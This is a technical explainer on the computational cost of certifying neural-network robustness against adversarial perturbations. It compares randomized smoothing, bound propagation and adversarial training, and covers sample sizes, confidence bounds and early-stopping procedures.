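# The Compute Cost of Certifying Neural Network Robustness in Training and at Inference

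## What does it mean to certify a network, and which costs are counted?

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a mathematical proof that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, can alter the network's prediction. Such proofs are needed because an attacker who knows an ordinary network can compute a small change to an image, often too faint for a person to see, that makes the network output the wrong class. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image an adversarial example. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke most defences that lacked proofs. A certificate guarantees that no attack can change the prediction using the perturbations it covers, but certification requires extra computation.

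CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a network receives 3,072 numbers. Consider a photograph of a frog that the network classifies as "frog". If an attacker may raise or lower each value by at most two of the 255 brightness steps, there are about 5^3072 possible images, counting whole steps only. That number has more than 2,000 digits. Running all these images through the network is impossible, so a certificate has to establish in another way that the output stays "frog" for all of them.

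The set of allowed perturbations, together with what the attacker knows, makes up the threat model. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, assume the strongest attacker, one with full access to the network's architecture and weights. Write S for the allowed set and f_y(x) for the score that the network gives class y on input x. To certify class y against another class y′, one looks at the smallest margin between them that the attacker can reach:

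$$m(y, y') = \min_{\delta \in S} \left[ f_y(x+\delta) - f_{y'}(x+\delta) \right]$$

If this minimum is positive for every other class y′, the prediction cannot change. Most deterministic methods compute either the minimum or a provable lower bound on it.

The certified radius at an input is the largest perturbation size for which a method can prove that the prediction stays constant. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) explains that this radius never exceeds the true robust radius, the largest distance within which the prediction is actually constant. A small certified radius can therefore result from either a fragile network or a weak proof.

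Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certificate holds at a chosen radius. Correctness has to be checked separately because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a critique of how researchers present certificates. A classifier that outputs "frog" for every image has a perfect certificate for each one. Test labels reveal its errors, but there are no labels in deployment, where an incoming image may already be an adversarial example with a certificate of its own.

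### Norms and radii

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a perturbation, and two norms are the most common in this literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so the frog example used an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 (with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1). The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget allows a few large changes or many small ones. For example, Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, 80 to each of ten pixels, 25 to each of a hundred, or 8 to each of a thousand.

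The ℓ∞ set is a cube and the ℓ2 set is a ball, and in high dimensions the two differ greatly. A cube that extends ε along each of d axes has corners at distance ε√d from its centre. The frog image has 3072 values, so √d is about 55, and an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 0.43 to cover the ℓ∞ cube of 2/255 and 1.74 to cover that of 8/255. Equivalently, as Li and colleagues describe, an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. On ImageNet, whose images usually enter the network at 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 therefore guarantees less than one brightness step per value. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 covers ℓ2 perturbations only up to length 2/255, because an ℓ2 perturbation can put its whole length into one value.

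A certified accuracy of 64% at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 and one of 49% at ℓ2 radius 0.5 concern different attackers, so they cannot be ranked against each other. Within one norm, certified accuracy also depends heavily on the radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at ℓ2 radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Over the same range, the standard accuracy of the best classifier for each radius fell from 67% to 44%.

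Costs do not carry over between norms either, because the norm largely determines which methods are usable. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of networks trained for certification, explain that methods which track bounds through the layers would have to enclose an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 in the full range of possible images, so they could prove nothing useful. Randomized smoothing has the advantage in that setting, but bound-based methods do better under ℓ∞. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, the best bound-based result is 64.4% certified accuracy at radius 2/255, against 52.0% for a recent form of randomized smoothing, and 35.4% against 14.6% at radius 8/255.

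### What kind of proof

Randomized smoothing gives a probabilistic certificate. Its smoothed classifier outputs the class that an underlying network, the base classifier, picks most often over random noisy copies of the input. Nobody can compute that vote exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues set the failure probability at 0.1%, which bounds the chance that an unlucky noise sample produces a certified radius within which the smoothed classifier is not robust. That chance comes from the sampling and does not depend on the attacker's skill. Over 10,000 test images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten.

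Deterministic certificates have no such error term, apart from rounding. Bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. Lipschitz methods instead build a network whose output changes by at most a known constant K times the change in its input. For two classes separated by the sign of a single score f(x), *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives the certified ℓ2 radius as |f(x)|/K. K depends only on the weights, so once it is known, the single forward pass that produces the prediction also provides the certificate.

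Verifiers also differ in what a failure to certify means. If a complete verifier finishes without a proof, an adversarial example exists. An incomplete verifier only bounds the minimum margin from below, so if the bound is negative, an adversarial example may exist or the bound may be loose. Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. In practice, people run complete verifiers with a time limit, which leaves some inputs undecided.

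A network's certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. *CTBENCH* reports results for a CIFAR-10 network that Mao and colleagues trained on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds. At ℓ∞ radius 2/255, plain interval bounds certified 0.62% of the test images, and a tighter incomplete method certified 23.31%. MN-BaB, a complete verifier that splits hard problems into cases, certified 64.41% of the same images on the same weights, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The strongest attack in the comparison left 67.69% of the images correctly classified, so about 3% had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

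### Adversarial training as the second baseline

Standard training is the obvious baseline for cost, but someone worried about attacks would probably not use it. The usual alternative is adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. They replace the ordinary loss L with its worst value over the allowed perturbations and look for weights θ that make this worst value small on average:

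$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. It starts from a random point near the image. At each step, it computes how the loss changes with each input value, moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pushes the result back into the allowed set if it falls outside. After several steps, the training algorithm updates the weights using the perturbed image instead of the original.

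Each PGD step needs a forward pass and a backward pass (the computation of gradients), roughly the same computation as a standard training step. If a standard training step on one batch takes time T, adding M attack steps raises the time to (M+1)T, so training with seven attack steps takes about eight times as long. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) removes most of the extra computation by reusing the backward pass of the weight update to improve the perturbation, and by training on the same batch several times in a row while making proportionally fewer passes through the data.

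Adversarial training does not prove robustness, because the search may have missed a worse perturbation, and the resulting networks are hard to verify. Mao and colleagues trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. It classified 88.67% of clean images correctly and 72.41% under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network from certified training, with 64.41% certified accuracy, reached 78.82% on clean images. Compared with adversarial training, certified training lowered clean accuracy by about ten points and accuracy under attack by nearly five, but provided guarantees on almost two thirds of the images.

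Whether certified training requires more or less compute depends on the baseline. In the same benchmark's analysis, interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest form of certified training, requires 2T per batch, twice as much as standard training and a quarter as much as seven-step PGD.

### Two units and three costs

The natural unit of compute is the forward pass at inference and T in training, and both depend on the network. Cohen and colleagues used about 100,000 forward passes per certificate, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti. That is about 0.15 milliseconds per pass for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 milliseconds for ImageNet. Counting passes removes this difference, but it leaves out memory and waiting time. Cullen and colleagues stress that smoothing can spread its passes over any number of GPUs and needs only enough memory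 to hold the model, while bound propagation may finish in a single pass but need much more memory.

With these units, we can separately measure the compute used to train the network, to certify a fixed test set once, and to certify every input that arrives in deployment. Research papers mostly report the first two. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often certification would succeed on similar new inputs, but it is not a guarantee for any particular one, so an operator who wants a guarantee for each prediction has to run the certification on each input.

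A rough calculation shows how far the three can differ. Mao and colleagues trained for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at radius 2/255. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb, standard training on that schedule takes the equivalent of 24 million forward passes. Smoothing in its simplest form takes the same amount, because it only adds noise to the training images. Interval training takes twice as much, but an interval certificate takes only about two forward passes, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds.

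| Cost in millions of forward passes | Smoothing, 100,000 samples | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 24 | 48 |
| Certifying 10,000 test images once | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Certifying 1 million queries | 100,000 | 2 |

Smoothing is the cheaper method to train and by far the more expensive one to use. Its saving of 24 million passes in training is gone after 240 certificates. (The two columns give guarantees in different norms, so they compare bills and not value for money.)

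Complete verification can take longer than training. The network with 64.41% certified accuracy took 36,000 seconds (10 hours) to train and 270,000 seconds (75 hours) to certify on the test set. That averages 27 seconds per image, which is manageable for 10,000 images, but a million queries at the same rate would occupy one GPU for more than ten months.

An operator may also skip certificates in deployment and rely on the test-set figure. A network certified by bounds then runs at its normal speed, with one forward pass per prediction. A smoothed classifier still needs many passes, because its prediction is a vote over noisy samples of the input. Cohen and colleagues used 100 samples for an uncertified ImageNet prediction, which took 0.15 seconds.

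### Reading wall-clock times

Running time determines what an operator pays, but it depends on the hardware as well as the method. In *CTBENCH*, the certification time for the same training method drops from 270,000 seconds at radius 2/255 to 56,000 at 8/255. Mao and colleagues ran the first experiment on an NVIDIA L4 and the second on an RTX 2080 Ti, so the nearly fivefold difference reflects both the radius and the GPU.

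Older figures are even harder to compare. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!*, seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 took about four days on a Titan X GPU. Dividing by eight suggests that standard training of that network would take about half a day. *Fast is better than free* (2020), written a year later, reports that standard CIFAR-10 training takes minutes, presumably with a smaller network, newer hardware and a shorter schedule. The factor of eight comes from the algorithm, so it doesn't depend on the network, hardware or schedule.

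Under a time limit, hardware can change the certified accuracy, because a faster GPU settles more inputs before time runs out. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an annual competition compares verification tools fairly. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and each team chooses between a V100 GPU, an A10G GPU and 64 virtual processors without a GPU. Each problem has its own time limit, which the organisers adjust for each tool's startup time. They give no bonus for speed, so the ranking reflects how many problems a tool solves within the limits.

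No comparable contest covers the different families of methods. Cullen and colleagues observe that the competition includes bound-based verifiers but not randomized smoothing or Lipschitz networks, and that comparisons of resource demands between families are rare. Comparing a smoothing time with a verifier time requires first converting both to counts of passes and training steps, and checking that the norm and radius match.

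## Why does randomized smoothing need so many forward passes?

A smoothing certificate depends on the share of noisy copies of an input that the base classifier assigns to the winning class. A large certified radius requires a share very close to 100%. Establishing that the share is that high takes many noisy copies, and each copy requires one forward pass.

### From a vote share to a radius

Randomized smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input. Let p be the probability that the base classifier assigns the noisy input to class A. If p is above one half, A wins the vote, and Cohen and colleagues proved that A goes on winning for every perturbation whose ℓ2 length is below

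$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The radius is zero at p = 0.5 and rises to 1.28σ at p = 0.9, 2.33σ at 0.99 and 3.09σ at 0.999.

The proof compares two clouds of points. The noisy copies of an input x form a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and a perturbation δ moves the centre by the length of δ. If the move is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, so the base classifier cannot behave very differently on them. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier, among all those that assign a share p of the first cloud to A, assigns the smallest share of the second cloud to A. By an argument similar to the Neyman-Pearson lemma in statistics, the worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its share of A in the shifted cloud is

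$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half exactly when δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). The linear classifier is consistent with the observed p, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii for the same votes, so the tight formula raised certified accuracy without extra computation.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it holds for a network of any size and architecture. This is why smoothing scaled to ImageNet when other certified defences could not. But because the method doesn't use the network's weights, the only way to get information about the network is to run it.

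### Sampling the vote

Computing p exactly would require running the network on every possible noise pattern, so smoothing estimates p from random samples. The estimate's error depends on the number of samples, not the number of input dimensions. A large photograph therefore needs no more samples than a thumbnail for the same precision, although each forward pass takes more compute.

Cohen and colleagues give two procedures, one of which, PREDICT, returns only a class. It runs n noisy copies of the input through the base classifier, counts the votes, and tests whether the top class's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. If the test cannot rule out a tie at significance level α, PREDICT abstains. With α = 0.001 and 100 copies divided between two classes, PREDICT returns a class if the vote is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34. It returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's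 true output with probability at most α.

More samples make abstentions rarer. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. These rates are for images that no attacker has altered. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the true winner, but can push the vote so close to a tie that PREDICT often abstains. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a variant of the theorem could certify a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

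CERTIFY returns a class together with a radius, in four steps:

1. It runs a pilot sample of 100 noisy copies and takes the most frequent class as its guess for A.
2. It draws 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many the base classifier assigns to A.
3. It converts the count into a lower bound on p that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above one half, it returns A and the radius that the theorem gives for the bound. Otherwise it abstains.

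The pilot adds only 0.1% to the number of forward passes, and it keeps the confidence bound valid by selecting the class before the main count. Selecting the top class and measuring its share on the same sample would favour classes that were overrepresented by chance. If the pilot selects the wrong class, that class's share in the main count will almost certainly be below one half, so the procedure abstains, which wastes the passes but does not produce a false certificate.

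CERTIFY also uses a simplification that makes it miss some inputs the full theorem could certify. The theorem uses the probabilities of both the top class and the runner-up, with R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). CERTIFY estimates only the first and counts all remaining votes as if they went to a single rival. If the base classifier classifies 45% of the noisy copies as "frog" and 6.1% as each of the other nine classes, the full formula gives a radius of 0.71σ, but CERTIFY abstains because 45% is below one half.

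The lower bound in step 3 is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which statisticians introduced in 1934. If k of the n copies fall in class A, the bound is the value p_L at which a count of k or more would occur with probability exactly α:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \, p_L^{\,i} \, (1-p_L)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

If the true p were below p_L, the probability of a count at least this high would be less than α. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, so it is valid for every n.

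The choice of confidence bound affects how many samples are needed to certify a given radius. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses the simpler Hoeffding bound in a worked example where all 100,000 samples agree, and gets a radius of 2.52σ. Clopper-Pearson gives 3.81σ on the same sample, and would reach 2.52σ with about 1,200 agreeing samples.

### The ceiling on the radius

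Consider the best possible case, in which the base classifier assigns every point in space to A. The true p is 1 and the true robust radius is infinite. CERTIFY cannot know this. It sees n votes out of n for A, and a classifier with p slightly below 1 could easily have produced the same result. With k = n, only one term of the sum remains, p_L^n = α, so

$$p_L = \alpha^{1/n}, \qquad R_{\max} = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

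No image can receive a radius above R_max, whatever the network. The table gives R_max for α = 0.001 and the radius when only 90% of the samples agree. The last column scales the 15 seconds that Cohen and colleagues measured for 100,000 samples on an RTX 2080 Ti.

| Samples n | Bound on p if all agree | Radius if all agree | Radius if 90% agree | Time per CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.76σ | 0.015 s |
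| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.11σ | 0.15 s |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.23σ | 1.5 s |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.26σ | 15 s |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.28σ | 150 s |

Each tenfold increase in the number of samples n raises the ceiling on the certified radius by less than the one before: 0.96σ, then 0.74σ, 0.61σ and 0.54σ. When all samples agree, the uncertainty 1 − p_L is close to ln(1/α)/n, or about 6.9/n, so ten times as many samples make it ten times smaller. But the tail of a Gaussian shrinks roughly as exp(−z²/2), so the larger z already is, the less it has to increase to make the tail ten times smaller. The square of the ceiling, measured in units of σ, therefore rises by roughly four with each tenfold increase in n.

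Large radii quickly become impractical to certify. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of 4σ takes around 100,000 samples, which is the right order of magnitude (the formula gives about 218,000). Doubling the maximum certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 7.62σ would take more than 500 trillion samples, or some 2,600 years per CIFAR-10 image on the same GPU.

The failure probability α has much less influence. Lowering the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a million would reduce the ceiling at 100,000 samples only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet is not very sensitive to α.

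Published results show this ceiling. Voráček and Hein certified 500 CIFAR-10 images at several noise levels. At σ = 0.25, where the ceiling is a radius of 0.95, certified accuracy was 46.8% at radius 0.75 and zero at 1.0. At σ = 0.5, where the ceiling is 1.91, certified accuracy was 17.4% at radius 1.5 and zero at 2.0. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) call these sudden drops "certified accuracy waterfalls" and note that they are worst at low noise levels.

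Raising σ increases the maximum certifiable radius without extra forward passes, but the base classifier then has to recognise noisier images. In Voráček and Hein's experiment, the share of images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly and certified at any radius fell from 88.0% at σ = 0.12 to 51.6% at σ = 1. Accuracy falls less for larger images, because the same noise per pixel destroys less of their content.

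Súkeník and colleagues showed that in high dimensions, σ can vary only slightly between nearby images if the certificate is to be valid. This limits the use of a large σ only for images on which the classifier is confident, since a perturbed image would then have a different noise level from the original. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999, the theory can't certify any neighbouring point whose noise level is less than 95.3% of the original's. For ImageNet the limit is 99.4%.

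### When some of the samples disagree

For most images, the votes aren't unanimous. If the true p is 0.9 and 90% of the copies agree, 1,000 samples give a radius of 1.11σ, compared with 1.28σ for an infinite sample. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises the radius by about 14%, and going to a million adds less than 1%.

With n samples, the bound is below the observed share p by about 3.1 standard errors, or 3.1 × √(p(1−p)/n), so taking ten times as many samples shrinks the gap by a factor of about 3.2. At n = 100,000, the bound is already 0.897, and more samples would raise it only slightly because the remaining limit comes from the network, not the sample size.

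The number of passes that an image needs therefore depends on how close its p is to the value that the target radius requires. Take a target of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, which is 2σ and requires p above 97.7%. If all copies agree, about 300 samples are enough. If 98% agree, it takes about 27,000, because the sample has to distinguish 98% from 97.7%. CERTIFY doesn't know in advance which case it faces, and it spends 100,000 passes on both. (Methods that lower n exploit this difference between easy and hard images.)

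The default of 100,000 samples has become a convention, and researchers who change the method usually keep that total. For example, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, studied certificates that combine votes under two noise distributions. They drew 50,000 samples from each distribution and 100,000 for the single-distribution baseline.

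### Measured times

The published times agree fairly well when converted to time per pass. Voráček and Hein measured 9.82 seconds for 100,000 samples on a CIFAR-10 image, using a 110-layer residual network like that of Cohen and colleagues. This is about 0.10 milliseconds per pass, compared with the earlier 0.15. On ImageNet they used only 10,000 samples, which took 8.65 seconds with the ResNet-50 network, or 0.87 milliseconds per pass.

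Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, report that standard smoothing with 100,000 samples takes 27.09 seconds per ImageNet image, averaged over 500 images. They used ResNet-50 on four Tesla V100 GPUs and processed 2,000 noisy copies at a time. If the four GPUs shared each image, each image took about 108 GPU-seconds, almost the same as Cohen and colleagues' 110 seconds. Extra GPUs shorten the wait, which matters for real-time use, but don't change the total computation.

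Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 15 seconds each takes about 42 GPU-hours. That covers one noise level, and papers usually report three or four. At 110 seconds each, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 1,530 GPU-hours, or 64 days on one GPU.

Cohen and colleagues therefore certified the full CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images, and those 500 take about 15 GPU-hours per noise level. Hong and colleagues did the same. With 500 images and a certified accuracy near 49%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, compared with one point for 10,000 images. A lead of one or two points on ImageNet may therefore be due to chance, unless both methods were run on the same 500 images and compared image by image.

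Another way to reduce the total computation is to make each pass require less of it, by pruning the base network or storing its weights at lower precision. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, point out that this produces a different model, to which the original guarantees may not apply. The compressed network therefore needs its own certificates. They also find that most refinements of smoothing add computation to the sampling.

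### Noise that survives rounding

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, and Voráček and Hein showed that rounding can produce false certificates. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, the result can be only some of the numbers the computer can store, and the original value determines which ones. A base classifier can use this pattern to identify the image the noise was added to.

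Voráček and Hein built such a classifier for a single pixel and smoothed it with σ = 0.5. Around the brightness 210/255, all 100,000 samples agreed, so the Clopper-Pearson bound certified the maximum radius of 1.9. Yet at brightness 0, which is 0.82 away, the smoothed classifier outputs the other class. A larger version achieved 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although every image had an adversarial example within distance 1. Voráček and Hein did not find the problem in the ordinary networks they tested, but they worry that a company could build such a classifier on purpose to pass an inspection.

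Their repair rounds every noisy pixel to a whole brightness step before it enters the network. Each noisy pixel can then take only a few thousand values. A program can calculate the probabilities of these values to any desired precision, and it draws the values directly using random integers. Certified accuracy on the 500 test images changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

Drawing fresh noise this way for each image raises the time from 9.82 to 31.70 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 8.65 to 129 seconds on ImageNet. If the program instead draws the noise once and reuses it for every image, the times fall to 9.87 and 8.67 seconds, an overhead of half a percent or less. Storing 100,000 noise samples at two bytes per value would take about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 and 30 gigabytes for ImageNet.

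With reused noise, each certificate still has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, but the failures are no longer independent, so one unlucky draw can produce false certificates for many images. The 0.1% bound also assumes that whoever chose the input did not know the noise. An operator who reuses noise in deployment would have to keep it secret, since an attacker who knew the samples could search for an input on which those samples produce a misleading vote.

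## How far can the number of samples be reduced?

CERTIFY runs 100,000 forward passes on every input, whether the votes are unanimous or nearly tied. The simplest way to save compute is to draw fewer samples for all inputs. The certificates remain just as reliable, because the Clopper-Pearson bound holds at 99.9% confidence for any sample size fixed in advance. But the certified radii shrink, much more for some inputs than for others, so most of the methods below adapt the sample size to the input.

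### Fewer samples for every input

Seferis, Burton and Kollias (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing (almost) in Real Time?*, reported that the average certified radius falls surprisingly little when the sample shrinks by two orders of magnitude or more. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, give the mathematical argument. With n samples, the lower bound on p is on average about

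$$p - z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. They put this bound into the radius formula, using a simple approximation to Φ⁻¹, and find that the relative loss hardly depends on p once p is above 0.8. If most inputs lie in that range, the average radius is a fraction of roughly 1 − 1.64z/√n of what an infinite sample would give, whatever the noise level. That is 95% for 10,000 samples, 83% for 1,000 and 46% for 100.

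Their measurements on seven of Cohen and colleagues' networks roughly agree. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the average radius was 0.385 with 10,000 samples, 0.319 with 1,000 and 0.203 with 100. Across all seven networks, cutting the samples from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13% to 30%, and cutting them to 100 reduced it by 45% to 56%. The abstract's figure of about 20% therefore fits a tenfold cut in samples but not a hundredfold one.

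Inputs vary widely around the average. The table gives the share of its 10,000-sample radius that an input loses with fewer samples, calculated from the Clopper-Pearson bound.

| Share of votes for the top class | Loss with 1,000 samples | Loss with 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23% | 53% |
| 99% | 11% | 39% |
| 90% | 10% | 38% |
| 60% | 40% | no certificate |
| 55% | 98% | no certificate |

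Using fewer samples shrinks the certified radius of inputs with unanimous votes by more than the formula predicts, because it lowers the maximum radius that can be certified. Borderline inputs lose their certificates entirely, but this barely changes the average radius because their radii were already small (0.21σ at 60% of the votes, compared with 3.20σ for a unanimous vote). The lost certificates would matter to an operator who needs one for every query.

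Seferis and colleagues also suggest profiling a network with 100 samples per input and extrapolating to larger samples. This would use little compute to estimate what a full run would certify, but the extrapolated radius is not itself a certificate.

### Stopping early at a fixed target radius

Often the operator only wants to know whether an input is robust at one chosen radius r. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, use this to stop early:

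1. A pilot sample selects the class A, as in CERTIFY.
2. The procedure runs 100 fresh noisy copies and computes both a lower and an upper confidence bound on p.
3. If the lower bound gives a radius of at least r, it certifies the input. If even the upper bound gives a radius below r, it gives up.
4. Otherwise it repeats steps 2 and 3 with 1,000 fresh copies, then 10,000, then 120,000, and abstains if the last stage is also inconclusive.

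Each of the four stages could issue a false certificate, so each may fail with probability at most α/4. With 100,000 samples, this stricter level would lower the largest radius that can be certified, so the last stage uses 120,000. A second parameter, β, limits the probability of giving up on an input that is robust at r, which loses a certificate but does not produce a false one.

As an example, take a CIFAR-10 image of a frog with σ = 0.25, and suppose that exactly 98% of the copies in every sample come out as "frog". CERTIFY counts 98,000 votes out of 100,000, obtains a lower bound of 0.9786, and returns a radius of 0.506 after 15 seconds. The staged procedure, with α = β = 0.001, gets these bounds:

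| Stage | Votes for "frog" | Lower bound on p | Upper bound on p | Passes so far, with pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 of 100 | 0.878 | 0.9997 | 200 |
| 2 | 980 of 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.992 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 9,800 of 10,000 | 0.975 | 0.984 | 11,200 |
| 4 | 117,600 of 120,000 | 0.9786 | not needed | 131,200 |

A target radius of 0.25 requires p above 0.841, so the procedure certifies the image at stage 1, after 200 passes. This takes 0.03 seconds and uses 500 times fewer passes than CERTIFY. A target of 0.55 requires p above 0.986, and the procedure stops at stage 3 without certifying the image. But a target of 0.5 requires p above 0.977, which is so close to the true value of 0.98 that the procedure needs stage 4 to decide. It then uses 131,200 passes in total, 31% more than CERTIFY.

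The method's average saving therefore depends on how many inputs are close to the threshold. Horváth and colleagues tested a noise-trained CIFAR-10 network at r = σ = 0.25. Stage 1 settled 75.4% of the images, and only 3.0% reached stage 4, but those 3.0% accounted for about 80% of all passes. The average was about 4,900 passes per image, 20 times fewer than CERTIFY. For a network trained to give consistent predictions under noise, the saving was 34-fold.

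At r = 0.75, the number of samples fell only five- to sixfold. Certifying this radius, which equals 3σ, requires p above 99.87%. Even if the vote is unanimous, establishing that takes about 6,100 samples at the stricter confidence level. The first two stages use fewer, so they can reject an image but cannot certify one.

Their headline figure of 55 times fewer samples comes from an ensemble of ten networks at r = 0.25. Certification time fell even further, by a factor of 67, because the last five networks don't run on a noisy copy if the first five agree. Both figures are relative to standard certification of the whole ensemble, which takes ten times as much compute as certifying one network. The ensemble was about seven times faster than standard certification of a single network, and it certified 70.4% of the images, against 66.0% for a single network trained the same way.

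### Checking after every sample

If 100 votes are too few to decide an image but 150 would be enough, fixed stages waste samples because the procedure must complete the next stage of 1,000. Computing an ordinary confidence interval after each vote and stopping at the first favourable one would not be valid, since each check adds another chance of error. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, solves this with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each sample, constructed so that with probability at least 1 − α, all of them contain p simultaneously. The procedure can therefore stop after any sample and the guarantee still holds.

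One way to construct such a sequence is to update the interval only when the sample size reaches a power of two. At 2^k samples, the interval may fail with probability α/(k(k+1)), and these probabilities add up to α over an unlimited run. Between updates the last interval remains valid, and it is never much wider than a newly computed one.

The other construction uses an imaginary betting game. For each candidate value p, consider a game that pays 1/p times the stake on a vote for A and 1/(1−p) times the stake on any other vote. If p is the true share, the game is fair and no strategy makes money on average. Before each vote, the bettor splits the whole wealth between the two outcomes in proportion to an estimate q̂ of the true share. For this, Voráček uses q̂ = (H + ½)/(t + 1), where H is the number of votes for A among the t votes so far. Starting from a wealth of 1, the bettor has after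 t votes

$$W_t(p) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \left(\frac{\hat q_i}{p}\right)^{x_i} \left(\frac{1-\hat q_i}{1-p}\right)^{1-x_i}$$

where x_i is 1 for a vote for A and 0 otherwise. In a fair game, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. With α = 0.001, the procedure can therefore discard every candidate p at which the bettor's wealth has reached 1,000. It certifies the input once it has discarded all values up to the threshold for the target radius. The bets do not depend on p, so one sequence of bets serves all candidates, and a program can work out the necessary vote counts in advance.

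For the frog image, the wealth formula gives a stopping point of about 90 samples at target 0.25 and about 70,000 at target 0.5. After the pilot, the staged procedure needed 100 samples at the first target and 131,100 at the second. Even an optimal test given the true share (98%) in advance would need about 39,000 samples on average at target 0.5.

Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1. The table gives the average number of samples per image.

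| Target radius | Fixed stages | Updates at powers of two | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

At radius 0.5, the time per image fell from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds. Betting uses 46 to 188 times fewer samples than CERTIFY's 100,000. The certificates from the staged method, which Voráček calls a heuristic, are just as valid, and only the choice of stages is a rule of thumb. The staged method has a built-in sample limit. A confidence sequence can continue indefinitely when p is at the threshold, so in practice an operator has to set a limit there too.

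Voráček also improves the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is looser than necessary because the vote count from n samples can take only n + 1 values. The new version uses a random number W between 0 and 1 to interpolate between neighbouring bounds. For a unanimous vote, the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n) instead of α^(1/n), so it is never lower than before. The change requires no extra passes, but the gain is usually small. With 100,000 samples and W = 0.5, the ceiling on the radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

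### Choosing the sample size without a target radius

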